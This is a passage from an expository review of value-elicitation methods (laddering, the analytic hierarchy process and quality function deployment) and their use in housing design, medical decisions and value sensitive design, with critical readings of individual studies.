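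### Weighting values and ranking designs

Belton and Gear's example concerns only the ranking of options. Residents compare security with family life without looking at any designs, so adding a duplicate design cannot change their weights. An architect who wants to know what her residents care about, and has no designs to score yet, can ignore the example.

The choice of scale directly affects the weights of the values. Changing the scale mostly stretches or squeezes the differences between weights, as it did for Person A, and changes the order only of values that were already close. Security may therefore stay in first place under a different scale, but its weight of 45 per cent depends on the convention used. If a designer divides a budget in proportion to the weights, the amount given to each value also depends on that convention.

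Order preservation matters whether people are comparing values or designs in a matrix. The effect of deleting an item also matters in both cases, because the two items that swapped places in Ishizaka and Siraj's matrix could have been values such as privacy and hospitality.

The missing range does little harm while the weights describe broad values, since nobody can say what the worst and best amounts of security are. It becomes a serious problem once the architect multiplies the weights by the scores of particular designs, but she can then go back to the residents with the actual rents and noise levels of those designs.

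## Uses in housing design and housing choice

Housing researchers have used laddering mostly to explain why residents want a feature, and the AHP mostly to rank features for planners and developers. One group in Iran went further and derived a set of design strategies from residents' ladders.

### From interviews to design strategies in Bushehr

Vahid Moghimi wrote a doctoral thesis at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia on mass housing in Bushehr, a city in south-western Iran where developers had built apartments without knowing much about what households valued. *Iranian household values and perception with respect to housing attributes* (Moghimi, Jusan and Izadpanahi, 2016) describes soft laddering interviews with 15 occupants of these apartments, followed by a hard-laddering questionnaire given to 150.

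The researchers call the things occupants wanted from their homes "value creators". They list beautiful surroundings, an efficient building with enough space, comfort, privacy, family closeness, and a pleasant environment that gives people energy. A separate paper on the interviews, *User values related to mass housing in Bushehr, Iran* (Moghimi, Mohd. Jusan and Mahdinejad, 2017), adds natural features and a healthy environment. Most of these are consequences, the most useful level of the ladder for an architect.

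In *Incorporating user values into housing design through indirect user participation*, Moghimi, Mohd. Jusan and colleagues (2017) used the questionnaire of 150 people to weight the value creators, then gave the results to a focus group of nine architects. The architects proposed design strategies for the building's organisation, interior, exterior and indoor environment.

The weights probably reflect how widespread each concern was among the 150 people. The researchers describe no pairwise ratings, so these were not AHP weights.

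### The house of quality

The architects used quality function deployment (QFD), which engineers developed at Mitsubishi's shipyards in Kobe in the 1960s and Toyota adopted in the 1970s. Its main tool is a matrix called the house of quality. The rows list what customers want, each with a weight, and the columns list actions the designers could take. In each cell, the designers record how much the action would help meet the want, usually as 9 for strong help, 3 for moderate, 1 for weak and 0 for none. They multiply each number by its row's weight and add up each column. A triangular "roof" above the columns, which gives the matrix its name, shows which actions help or hinder each other.

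For the block of flats, a small version with invented figures might look like this:

| What residents want | Weight | Thicker floors | Fewer flats on each landing | Shared guest room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To sleep during the day | 0.40 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| To have family to stay | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| To feel safe at home | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **3.60** | **2.30** | **3.15** |

When strong help scores 9, thicker floors rank first and fewer flats on each landing rank last. Some analysts use 5 instead, which changes the scores to 2.00, 2.30 and 1.75 and puts fewer flats on each landing first. The residents' weights are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on the number used for "strong", as it can in the AHP.

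The matrix requires the architect to record which want each expense is meant to serve. An engineer can challenge any cell, but residents can't easily do so if they never see the matrix. Moghimi and colleagues accurately call their procedure "indirect user participation", since the occupants said what they wanted and the architects worked out what would provide it. An occupant who asked for privacy might also have had a view on whether a particular floor plan provided it.

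Builders have also used QFD without laddering. *Applied Quality Function Deployment in Residential Construction Projects* recommends it because many faults in new homes are found only after construction. *Quality Function Deployment (QFD)*, a paper from the lean-construction movement, which tries to reduce waste in building, blames the method's failures in construction on engineers who push physical solutions and define the end user poorly. It also finds little evidence that users' feelings affect the designs. Laddering could help with this by adding items such as family closeness to the rows of the QFD matrix.

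The AHP can supply the weights for the rows. *Identifying and Prioritizing Effective Factors for Increasing Satisfaction of Mass Building Projects* (Safaie, Zareie and colleagues, 2024) combines a fuzzy AHP with QFD, and *Adaptation of quality function deployment (QFD) and analytic hierarchy process (AHP) methods* (2026) does something similar for façade design. An architect could therefore use ladders for the rows, pairwise ratings for the weights and the house of quality for the designs. The Bushehr project used two of these, the ladders and the house of quality.

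### What people want a home for

The Dutch researchers Henny Coolen and Joris Hoekstra published an early study of this kind in 2001, on how values determine which housing attributes people prefer. They followed means-end theory in treating housing preferences as goal-directed. Hoekstra later also worked with philosophers of technology. Elsinga, Hoekstra and colleagues (2020) observe in *Toward Sustainable and Inclusive Housing* that "value" in writing about housing usually means the price of a house. Some researchers have used marketing methods to study the values behind people's preferences, but Elsinga and colleagues found no work that explicitly connected moral values to housing policy and design.

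Sadeghlou and Emami (2023), in *Residential preferences and satisfaction*, interviewed 60 residents of Gonbad Kavoos, a city in northern Iran, and found six main means-end chains. The chains linked attributes (home size, number of bedrooms, a green yard, a detached house, and the management and reputation of the neighbourhood) to the values of benevolence, hedonism, achievement, power and security. Social and economic groups differed in which chains they followed.

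These values seem quite different from the privacy and family closeness that Moghimi and colleagues reported, although both studies used laddering interviews with residents of Iranian cities. Part of the difference probably comes from the coding. All five value names in the Gonbad Kavoos study appear in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of basic human values, and residents are unlikely to have used a word like "hedonism" to describe a yard. Standard names make studies easier to compare, but they are less helpful to architects, who need concrete requirements such as a third bedroom and would not know how to design for power.

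Two groups can also want the same feature for different reasons. Nascimento da Silva and Miron (2017), in *Hierarchy of Value Perceived by Groups of Users About Their Neighbourhood*, studied Cidade Baixa, a district of bars and restaurants in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil. Residents and traders had been arguing about noise at night, and the city had set up a working group and changed the bars' opening hours. They interviewed seven residents and six traders, all members of associations that had taken part in the talks. Both groups thought nightlife gave the district its bohemian character and made it sociable. Residents linked this to happiness, and traders linked it to prosperity and accomplishment.

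Knowing that the residents liked the nightlife too is useful to a council. However, the two groups were arguing about noise, and none of the chains that Nascimento da Silva and Miron list as their main results starts from noise. A map of what people like about a place is therefore little help in deciding when the bars should close.

The sample was small partly because Nascimento da Silva and Miron followed Coolen and Hoekstra's rule of stopping when further interviews add nothing new. They also took into account the time they had. The rule works well for finding common reasons, but it can end the interviews before they reach a household with an unusual one, such as the night nurse's.

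### Asking people who have moved in

Several Brazilian studies use means-end chains to evaluate finished housing. Brito and Formoso (2014) explain in *Using the Means-End Approach to Understand Perceived Value by Users* that researchers took this approach because critics had accused Brazil's social housing of systematically failing to meet residents' requirements, but most evaluations covered only the buildings' attributes and left out what the homes did for people.

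Hentschke, Formoso and colleagues (2014), in *A Method for Proposing Valued-Adding Attributes in Customized Housing*, worked with a small building company near Porto Alegre that had given buyers three months to choose from a menu of options, most at extra cost. They later interviewed 42 households and laddered the three most important changes that each had made or still wanted. People chose tiled floors because they made a room feel spacious and wooden floors because they felt warm, and they linked both qualities to a pleasant home. Those who wanted to open the kitchen to the living room wanted to be together, which they linked to family integrity and well-being.

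The company had already offered most of the changes that people made or wanted afterwards. Some buyers had chosen finishes that were not on the menu, and others seem not to have known what was on it. Many said they had never heard of the open kitchen, and by the time they moved in it was too late to add one without altering the building's structure. These families needed a clearer menu rather than a new design. The laddering results are a further reason to put the kitchen at the top of that menu, since it is hard to change later and matters to family life.

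Hentschke and colleagues also asked how satisfied people were with their homes. Rating the floor, wall and ceiling finishes one point higher was associated with an overall rating almost half a point higher, and the association was nearly as strong for the layout of the kitchen and living room. They conclude that better finishes are likely to raise satisfaction, but people who are happy with their home may also rate its finishes higher.

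Miron, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, in *Post-Occupancy Evaluation to Assess Value Generation in Social Housing Projects*, evaluated three projects in southern Brazil. Before each survey they drew a value map from project documents and discussions with the housing providers. They used it to write a questionnaire, then drew a second map from the residents' answers. Some of the results were:

| | Refurbished block, 42 flats | Estate, 469 flats | Resettlement, 156 houses |
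|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 27 | 81 | 67 |
| Home works better than the previous one | 57% | 47% | 83% |
| Dissatisfied with the space in the kitchen | 18% | 62% | 52% |
| Reasons to stay, as a share of all reasons given to stay or leave | 95% | 35% | 90% |

In the resettlement project, more than half of the residents were dissatisfied with the kitchen, yet 83 per cent thought the house worked better than their last one. These answers are consistent because 77 per cent of the residents had come from informal settlements. The houses had one bedroom, but 46 per cent held four or more people, and about 65 per cent of households had already built an extension. A provider who asked only whether residents were better off would have considered the project a success and might have built the same small houses again.

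Complaints about the estate's management company made up 22 per cent of all the good and bad points that residents mentioned, more than complaints about the flats themselves. No floor plan would have prevented these complaints, but the architect of the forty flats could raise them with the housing association, which will have to clean the stairs and mend the lift.

In all three projects, a sense of ownership was one of the main reasons for staying, and too little space was the main reason for wanting to leave. The housing programmes had aimed to improve living conditions, but residents seemed to care as much about owning their homes, partly because owners in the resettlement project felt free to alter them. Still, the maps drawn for the resettlement project before and after the survey were very similar, so the providers had understood much of what mattered to residents.

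### Small gaps between large lists

The AHP studies of housing mostly ask the public to weight criteria that researchers have chosen. In *Housing environment preference of young consumers in Guangzhou, China*, Wu (2010) found that the young people surveyed gave the most weight to public transport (11.72 per cent), followed by closeness to work (10.22), a sense of safety (9.74), medical facilities (8.54) and schools (8.50). Wu acknowledges that the sample was relatively small.

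These five criteria have less than half of the total weight. No other criterion can have more than 8.50 per cent, so at least seven more must share the rest, making at least twelve in all. The leading criterion has only 1.4 times the weight of the fifth, and the fourth and fifth differ by 0.04 of a percentage point. A change of scale moved Person A's weight for autonomy by twice the gap between public transport and closeness to work. A planner could reasonably conclude that young people in Guangzhou cared about all five, but she can learn little from their order.

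The list of criteria also affects the result. Public transport and closeness to work are both ways to have a short journey, and together they have 22 per cent of the weight. If Wu had asked about "a short journey to work" as one item, it would probably have either led by a wide margin or received much less than 22 per cent, depending on how splitting a criterion affects people's answers.

Zhuang and Fu (2023), in *Housing preference structures in East Asia*, found nearly the opposite in southern Taiwan, where the condition of the housing mattered more than its price, and location and transport came last. They also found that preferences changed gradually from the north of the island to the less crowded south. People there may need public transport less than young workers in Guangzhou. But Zhuang and Fu compared broad headings, while Wu's figures are for single items, and the two studies surveyed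 different kinds of people. The contrast is a good reason not to copy another city's weights, but only weak evidence of why preferences differ.

### What pairwise rating adds to a simple ranking

Ranking a list is much easier than comparing every pair on it. Ismail, Rozman and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Priorities in Housing Preferences Studies using Ranking Method*, used both ranking and AHP pairwise comparison in Malaysia, with 105 respondents and seven criteria from earlier research. They scored the rankings with the Garrett technique, which converts each rank to points from a standard table, here from 79 for first place to 13 for last, and averages the points. The last column of the table below rescales these averages to add up to 1 so that they can be compared with the AHP weights.

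| | Average points | AHP weight | Points rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and space | 59.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Location | 59.31 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Type of housing | 52.86 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Facilities | 48.47 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Safety | 47.89 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Neighbourhood | 41.65 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Management services | 26.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The ranking and the AHP give the same order. Ismail and colleagues take this as confirmation of the results, but the two methods were not independent, because they used the ranking to set up the AHP. Their AHP table also looks like a single set of ratings. The figures within each column stand in simple ratios such as 2, 3 and 4 to 1, whereas combining the separate ratings of 105 people would almost never produce whole numbers. The ratings also break the AHP's basic rule that the two halves of the matrix must be reciprocals of each other. Size is 4 times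 as important as management services in one column and 6 times as important in another.

Size's lead over location is also doubtful. Ismail and colleagues count 107 placings for size although only 105 people answered, so a few respondents must have placed it more than once. Dividing size's points by 107 instead of 105 lowers its average to 58.4, which puts location first.

If the AHP weights had come from the respondents, they would have shown how much more important respondents considered one attribute than another. A ranking shows that safety comes after size, but the gap between them comes from the standard table of points. In pairwise ratings, people judge that gap themselves. In the Malaysian figures, safety would receive 9 per cent of a budget under one method and 14 per cent under the other. But the comparison cannot show whether people judge such gaps reliably.

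The simple ranking shows disagreement that the weights hide. More people ranked the type of housing first (29) than any other criterion, but 13 ranked it last, while only 4 ranked size last. People evidently disagreed about whether they wanted a house or a flat, but almost all of them wanted enough room. An architect who only needs to know which criteria most residents rank near the top, and where they disagree, could ask for a ranking instead of the 21 pairwise comparisons that seven criteria require.

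### Did anyone build from the results?

None of these studies followed a building from the residents' ladders or weights through to occupancy. Moghimi and colleagues ended with the architects' strategies. Hentschke and colleagues ended with a one-hour meeting at the building company, where the director and designers liked the diagrams and found them useful for decisions such as whether a laundry area should be open. Miron and colleagues studied occupied homes that had not been designed from a value map. So researchers have shown that the methods can give builders information they lacked, but not that residents end up with better homes.

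Stated preferences, choices and reported satisfaction are different kinds of evidence, and one cannot replace another. The young people in Guangzhou stated preferences without having to pay for them. The buyers near Porto Alegre made choices and usually paid for them, but a buyer who had never heard of the open kitchen could not choose it, so her choice does not show that she was indifferent to it. Residents who have moved in can report how satisfied they are, but their answers depend on their previous housing, as the resettled families' did. The housing association could not use the nurse's stated preference for quiet as proof that thick walls had worked. It would need to ask whether she now sleeps.

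A fair test would need two similar blocks with the same budget. One architect would work from ladders and weights and the other from the association's usual brief, and the association would allocate the flats by lot. After a year, someone who had worked on neither building would ask both sets of residents about the consequences people had named in the interviews, such as sleeping during the day or having family to stay. A third block could usefully be added, where the architect used the 40 to 50 hours that the interviews would take to show residents her drawings and revise them. That might work just as well, but the studies so far don't show whether it would.

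The architect can still write down each household's most important consequences before she starts drawing, even if she is building only one block, and go back after a year to ask about them. She would have no comparison group, but she would find out, for example, whether the nurse can sleep while the trumpet player practises upstairs.

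## Uses in medical decisions and medical ethics

Like the residents of the flats, a patient choosing a treatment often has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. Having patients rate each thing from 1 to 10 is the easiest way to find out what matters to them, but a doctor may learn little from the ratings, as a Canadian survey on care near the end of life shows.

### When almost everything is very important

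Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, surveyed 810 patients aged 50 or over in 20 family practices. The patients rated how important nine things would be to their care. The median rating was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having death prolonged. Avoiding machines and tubes got 9. Living as long as possible got 8 in the table of results, though the article's discussion gives it 10. A doctor couldn't tell from these ratings whether to put a patient on a breathing machine that might give her another month.

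Howard and colleagues expected patients who cared more about a long life to care less about comfort, but the correlation between the two ratings was slightly positive, at 0.08. The patients also chose the treatment they would want if they needed life support. Thirty per cent chose comfort care only, 36 per cent chose machines for a short time, and 8 per cent chose every possible measure, including resuscitation. The ratings barely predicted these choices, with a strength of relation between 0.03 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

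The researchers conclude that patients may not recognise that they will have to make trade-offs. That is plausible, but patients can consistently want both comfort and a long life, and the questionnaire never told them they had to choose. The patients were also mostly well, with an average age of 66, so few can have been facing the decision. Both explanations support the researchers' advice to use questions that make people compare, such as ranking or dividing a fixed number of points. The AHP's pairwise questions also do this.

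### Choosing a test for bowel cancer

Bowel cancer screening suits the AHP because several tests work and they differ in how unpleasant they are. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the inside of the bowel directly. The patient has to prepare for it and risks complications, but needs it only every ten years. The faecal immunochemical test detects blood in a stool sample that the patient collects at home every year.

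For *Comparison of patient preferences for fecal immunochemical test or colonoscopy*, Yinghui Xu and colleagues questioned people who had just had both. They sent stool kits to 2,336 patients who had appointments for a colonoscopy at the University of Iowa's hospital, and 954 completed everything. The 667 whose answers were consistent enough gave these average weights and scores:

| | Weight | Stool test | Colonoscopy |
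|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.457 | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| Avoiding complications | 0.321 | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| Preparation, frequency and procedure | 0.223 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| **Overall** | | **0.517** | **0.483** |

The AHP ranked the stool test narrowly first, but more patients chose colonoscopy when finally asked directly. Before reading detailed descriptions of the tests, 60 per cent preferred the stool test and 20 per cent colonoscopy. After reading the descriptions and making the comparisons, 40 per cent preferred the stool test and 46 per cent colonoscopy.

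Of the 382 people who had first preferred the stool test, 139 switched to colonoscopy, while only 7 of 130 switched the other way. The description of accuracy probably persuaded many of those who switched to colonoscopy. Xu and colleagues point out that a stool test every year and a colonoscopy every ten years lengthen people's lives equally. Colonoscopy therefore offers no advantage to a patient who cares about accuracy because she doesn't want to die of cancer, but it does to one who wants to be sure today. A laddering question, "Why is accuracy important to you?", would have distinguished these patients, but the AHP gives accuracy the same weight for both.

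The list of criteria also left out cost. When the researchers asked patients to imagine that both tests cost them the same, 43 per cent preferred the stool test and 42 per cent colonoscopy. When the hypothetical prices were $40 for the stool test and $4,000 for colonoscopy, 77 per cent preferred the stool test and 17 per cent colonoscopy. That change is far larger than the gap between the overall scores, so a patient who has to pay for her own test could not rely on the scores.

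Hyams, Golden and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating preferences for colorectal cancer screening in individuals under age 50*, studied an age group that earlier studies had mostly left out. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, lowered the recommended starting age for screening from 50 to 45. Hyams and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit 579 Americans who had never had a screening test. Participants scored three tests, the third being a CT scan of the bowel every five years, and compared the criteria in pairs.

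| | Under 50 (161 people) | 50 and over (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the test's effectiveness | 0.585 | 0.495 |
| Weight of its features, such as preparation and complications | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| Weight of the screening plan (frequency and follow-up) | about 0.165 | about 0.165 |
| Colonoscopy scored highest | 58% | 38% |
| Stool test scored highest | 33% | 56% |
| CT scan scored highest | 10% | 6% |

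The two age groups rated the tests similarly. They differed mainly in how heavily they weighted the tests' features, which was enough to reverse the result. If the older group had kept its own ratings but used the younger group's weights, colonoscopy would have won by about 0.36 to 0.35 instead of losing by 0.345 to 0.366. A doctor who assumed that everyone wanted the most effective test would therefore suit the younger group better than the older one.

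These figures describe only the people who answered the questionnaire consistently. Of 556 complete sets of answers, Hyams and colleagues kept the 247 with a consistency ratio below 0.18. They report that earlier AHP studies of bowel screening had excluded between 22 and 74 per cent of participants.

The exclusions probably affected the result. People with lower health literacy (more difficulty understanding medical information) were more likely to fail the check. Among those who passed, the people the AHP matched with the CT scan had lower health literacy on average than the others, so the full sample may have contained more people who leaned towards the scan. Hyams and colleagues suspect that unsure participants defaulted to the middle option. If so, the excluded answers would reflect confusion more than preference.

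At the end of the exercise, about 60 per cent of participants named the test the AHP had ranked first for them. About 43 per cent would have matched by chance if their stated choices had been spread across the three tests in the same proportions as the AHP results. Hyams and colleagues think their result is similar to the 0.57 in the Iowa study, but that figure is a kappa coefficient, which already allows for chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On that measure, the Iowa patients, who had been through both tests, agreed with their AHP results more closely than the online participants did. This may be because people who know what the options are like are better at judging them, though the Iowa study also offered only two tests.

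### What patients and professionals want from a drug

*Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process* reports that several studies have found differences between what physicians think patients prefer and what patients actually prefer. A doctor could fill in such a questionnaire much faster than her patients could, but her answers might not match theirs. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the country's health system, tested for such differences in 2010 with drugs for depression.

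*Integrating patients' views into health technology assessment* (Danner, Hummel and colleagues, 2011) describes two workshops, one with twelve people who had recovered from major depression and one with seven professionals who treated it. Participants used electronic keypads to compare pairs of treatment outcomes and discussed each rating. IQWiG had taken the outcomes from its earlier assessments.

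| Outcome | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Response (symptoms fall by half) | 0.324 | 0.061 |
| Better cognitive function | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Less anxiety | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Better social function | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| No relapse | 0.091 | 0.144 |
| Remission | 0.085 | 0.475 |
| Less pain | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| No other serious side effects | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| No suicide or attempted suicide | 0.026 | 0.022 |
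| No other side effects | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| No sexual dysfunction | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose one drug produces a response in ten more patients per hundred than a second drug, while the second brings ten more per hundred into remission, meaning their symptoms largely disappear. The patients' weights favour the first drug by nearly four to one, whereas the professionals' weights favour the second by nearly eight to one.

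The difference is easier to understand from the discussions than from the numbers. The patients said that, in their experience, most people with depression never function fully again, so they valued getting to a moderate level quickly during an acute episode, though they still cared about full recovery. The professionals may have thought remission more achievable, or they may have been thinking of the years after the episode. Better information might bring the two groups' weights together if they disagree about what is likely, but not if they disagree about how much a bad month matters compared with a good year.

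The weight for suicide is surprisingly low. Participants said that serious side effects such as suicide were rare and so a less immediate threat. They seem to have judged how likely the outcome was as well as how bad it would be. If IQWiG then multiplied the weight by the number of suicides in a drug trial, it would count their rarity twice. Asking participants to compare stated changes, such as one fewer suicide in a thousand patients with ten more remissions in a hundred, would have avoided this.

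A later German study found a similarly puzzling result. Dintsios and Chernyak (2026), in *How do patients with primary hypertension assess different endpoints of their treatment*, report that 26 people with high blood pressure gave avoiding a stroke a weight of 0.320 and avoiding death a weight of 0.297. Some people think that living with severe disability after a stroke would be worse than dying. Some participants may instead have rated stroke highly because it seemed more likely than death. Because the gap and the sample are both small, it would be unwise to base a treatment policy on this result.

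Danner and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. The patients and the professionals both had consistency ratios below 0.10, and the same six outcomes received 85 per cent of the patients' total weight and 89 per cent of the professionals'. Because the groups agreed on these six, IQWiG could use such a result to decide which outcomes to study. The weights within the six are harder to use, because the groups divided them differently and the outcomes overlap. A patient in remission has normally also had a response, so a tree of separate criteria fits this case badly.

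Other German researchers planned to ask people living with dementia the same kind of questions and compare their answers with physicians' judgments. The protocol, *Elicitation of quantitative, choice-based preferences for Person-Centered Care*, gives a good reason for choosing the AHP. The method produces weights for each individual, and dementia takes a different course in each person.

### What "evidence" means to people with sore joints

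Laddering can show what a patient has in mind when she says something is important. Tsui, Boon and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the role of scientific evidence in consumer evaluation*, interviewed 25 Canadians who had treated their osteoarthritis with natural health products, which are non-prescription remedies made from natural ingredients. Thirteen had used only glucosamine or chondroitin, and a reference database rated the scientific evidence for these as good or strong. The other twelve had also used bromelain or a sulphur compound called MSM, and the database rated the evidence for these as weak or unclear.

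The two groups rated the importance of evidence almost identically, at 8.0 and 7.9 out of 10, whereas the first group should have rated it higher if people chose remedies by weighing the evidence. In the first group, 46 per cent mentioned evidence as a reason for choosing a product, compared with 58 per cent in the second.

The ladders suggest why. Participants connected evidence with less pain, but they often took it to mean that a product had fewer side effects. None of them said that stronger evidence made a benefit more likely, which is how a doctor would understand it. In both groups' value maps, these consequences led to less pain and easier daily activities, and then to quality of life and independence. Most participants had heard about the research from friends, relatives, health professionals or the media, and they gave more weight to the advice of people they trusted than to the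 research itself.

A pharmacist who wants to help these customers should therefore tell them what the studies found about side effects, and not assume that the word "proven" is enough. Judging by the ladders, many of these people would weight the same concern twice if an AHP hierarchy listed both "scientific evidence" and "few side effects".

The study is small, and all 25 people had used glucosamine, so the groups overlapped. Tsui and colleagues drew a link on the map only if at least three people in a group had made it, which kept 54 per cent of the links for the first group and 62 per cent for the second. As with the wine coolers, a chain on the map may combine the reasoning of different people. The finding about side effects is better supported, because it also came up in the interviews themselves.

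### Do these exercises lead to better choices?

Few patients will encounter the AHP in a consultation. Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues (2025), in *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, looked for computational tools that use a patient's preferences to guide that patient's own treatment. They found 45, of which 14 weighed several criteria against each other and two used the AHP. Both were for chronic limb-threatening ischaemia, in which poor blood flow can lead to the loss of a leg.

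Their search covered only decisions about individual patients, so it would not have counted the IQWiG workshops. Managers have used the AHP more. A 2009 review for IQWiG, which Danner and colleagues summarise, found 55 applications in health care. Of these, 44 per cent concerned managing organisations and 13 per cent concerned decisions that doctors and patients made together.

Among the tools in the 2025 review, Fusiak and colleagues also found only one that clinicians had tried, and the clinicians did not accept it. Time is an obstacle. Hyams and colleagues think an AHP exercise would be too burdensome in a short appointment and suggest that patients do it at home beforehand.

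*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) combined 43 randomised trials of exercises that ask patients to work out what matters to them, for example with a worksheet or a website. In the 11 trials that reported how many people made a choice that conflicted with their stated values, the exercises reduced that share by 4 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one person in 25. Patients also felt somewhat less torn about the decision.

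The best results came from programs that ask people to rate what matters to them and then calculate which option fits their ratings best. Witteman and colleagues advise developers to consider these programs, but they also see the result as circular. The program tells a patient which option matches her ratings, and the researchers then count her choice as good if it matches them. A patient who rated everything carelessly and followed the recommendation would count as a success. Witteman and colleagues also warn that people making imaginary decisions strongly influenced their main findings. In one large set of experiments, for example, healthy adults imagined having colon cancer.

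Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise in which people judge sets of features and the program adapts later questions to earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between choices and values, but people who did it felt no clearer about their values and no less torn. It may have helped them without their noticing, or it may have steered them towards the option that the calculation favoured.

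Only two of the 43 trials used the AHP, both for men deciding about screening for prostate cancer. In the first, with 199 men, screening fell overall but rose among African American men. In the second, with 242 African American men, screening rose. More screening is not better or worse in itself, since some men would rather know and others would rather avoid a biopsy they may not need. Witteman and colleagues report no effect on the match between choices and values for either trial, so nobody has yet shown that the AHP helps patients choose what they value.

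The exercises also share a limit that laddering could ease. Witteman and colleagues caution that a program with a fixed list may not let patients add something that matters to them. If a man dreads the prostate test because his brother died after treatment, the list probably won't include that reason.

### Six principles and four dilemmas

Page's study, the source of Person A, is the most direct test of the AHP against moral judgment. She wanted to know whether the importance people give to the principles of medical ethics predicts what they think in a particular case. She used the four principles of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice), which dominate the teaching of medical ethics, and added truth-telling and confidentiality.

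Her participants were 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland, with an average age of 21.5. They first read four dilemmas, about fertility treatment, a doctor whose right to privacy conflicted with the safety of future patients, a patient who wanted to end their own life, and a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses. For each, they rated from 1 to 7 how ethical the action was and whether they would do the same. Then they compared the six principles in 15 pairs, using general statements with an example from medicine and another from business. Finally, they ranked the principles directly.

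| | Average weight | Standard deviation | Ranked in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 0.25 | 0.12 | 57% |
| Justice | 0.16 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Autonomy | 0.16 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 0.11 | 16% |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | 0.10 | 17% |

Non-maleficence was weighted significantly higher than every other principle. Its weight was about one and a half times that of the next principle, not twice that of any other, as Page describes it. The students' direct rankings also put non-maleficence first, but otherwise mostly differed from the weights. Half the students ranked justice in their top two and only 16 per cent ranked confidentiality there, yet the two principles have the same average weight. Since the same people answered both questions within an hour, at least one of the two measures reflected something other than a settled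 view.

The weights did not predict the judgments. Page calculated 24 correlations, one for each principle in each dilemma. They ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was significant. The results were the same for what students would do themselves. With 94 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.20 to reach significance, so the study could have missed weak correlations, though it would probably have found strong ones.

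Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when they decide. The result has several other possible explanations. She thinks the narrow spread of the weights may have hidden a relationship, but this is unconvincing because rescaling a measure doesn't change its correlations, and the students' weights differed a good deal. Non-maleficence, for example, had a weight of 0.48 for one student and 0.07 for another.

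Inconsistent answers are a better explanation, because the students' average consistency ratio was 0.32 and random error pulls correlations towards zero. Leaving out the most inconsistent students did not change the average weights, but errors can cancel out in an average and still weaken a correlation.

The abstract questions may also help explain the result. A student who agrees in general that doing no harm comes first has not said what counts as harm to a child whose parents refuse a transfusion. Page suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters. She cites a study by Landau and Osmo in which Israeli social workers gave the principles different importance from one case to the next. These were practicing professionals, so the youth and inexperience of Page's students can't be the whole explanation, although doctors who face such cases every week might have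 firmer views.

The study's main weakness is that it left out half of the AHP. In the house example, the family's weights led to a choice only after they had scored each house on each criterion. Page's students weighted the principles but never judged how well each action respected them. Two students might both put non-maleficence first, yet one might approve of a transfusion because it prevents death while the other disapproves because it could cut the child off from the family. Both would be following their principles, but their answers would cancel out in the correlation. The weights could therefore fail to predict the students' answers even if every student had reasoned carefully from the principles.

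The bowel screening studies collected both general weights and judgments of the specific options, and the calculated preferences matched people's choices more often than chance would. The comparison with Page's study is loose, because choosing a test is simpler than resolving a moral dilemma and participants chose right after the exercise. But Howard and colleagues' patients also gave only general ratings, and those were almost as poor a guide to treatment as Page's weights were to ethics. Similarly, an architect who knows only that a tenant puts privacy first still has to show the tenant the floor plan with the open kitchen and ask whether it intrudes on their privacy, since another tenant who gives privacy the same weight might not mind it.

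## Whose values are counted, and what weights cannot settle

An architect can correct a misleading weight by showing a tenant the floor plan, but only if she knows the tenant exists. The forty households who will move in first are easy to find. If the block stands for sixty years and a household stays for ten on average, about 240 households will live there, and an architect who interviews only the first forty will have reached a sixth of them. She may also have left out the cleaner, the children or the neighbours who lose their afternoon sun.

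### People nobody asked

Value sensitive design separates direct stakeholders, who use the design, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, ask designers to look for both and to justify including the people the design will probably affect most. They add that explaining why some groups did not take part can be equally important. If the architect writes that she did not interview the neighbours because planning rules already protect their light, the neighbours can at least dispute her reason.

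Designers sometimes overlook people on whom their designs place a new burden. Alina Pommeranz and colleagues, who study value elicitation in design, describe a system for detecting falls in nursing homes. To protect residents' privacy, its designers replaced live camera images with a virtual model of the room. Relatives and carers could now watch an elderly person at any hour, and the designers had not considered the moral burden of being able to do so.

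A list of stakeholders by role can also look complete and still miss some people. Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021), in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, want designers to consider individual and community identity as well, a change they connect with the debate about systemic racism in the United States. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, gives two examples of what roles such as "washroom user" and "driver" leave out. A soap dispenser in a public toilet ignored people with darker skin because its infrared sensor could not detect their hands. Car makers have designed for a standard seating position that suits men better than women, who sit further forward on average and are more likely to be injured in a crash.

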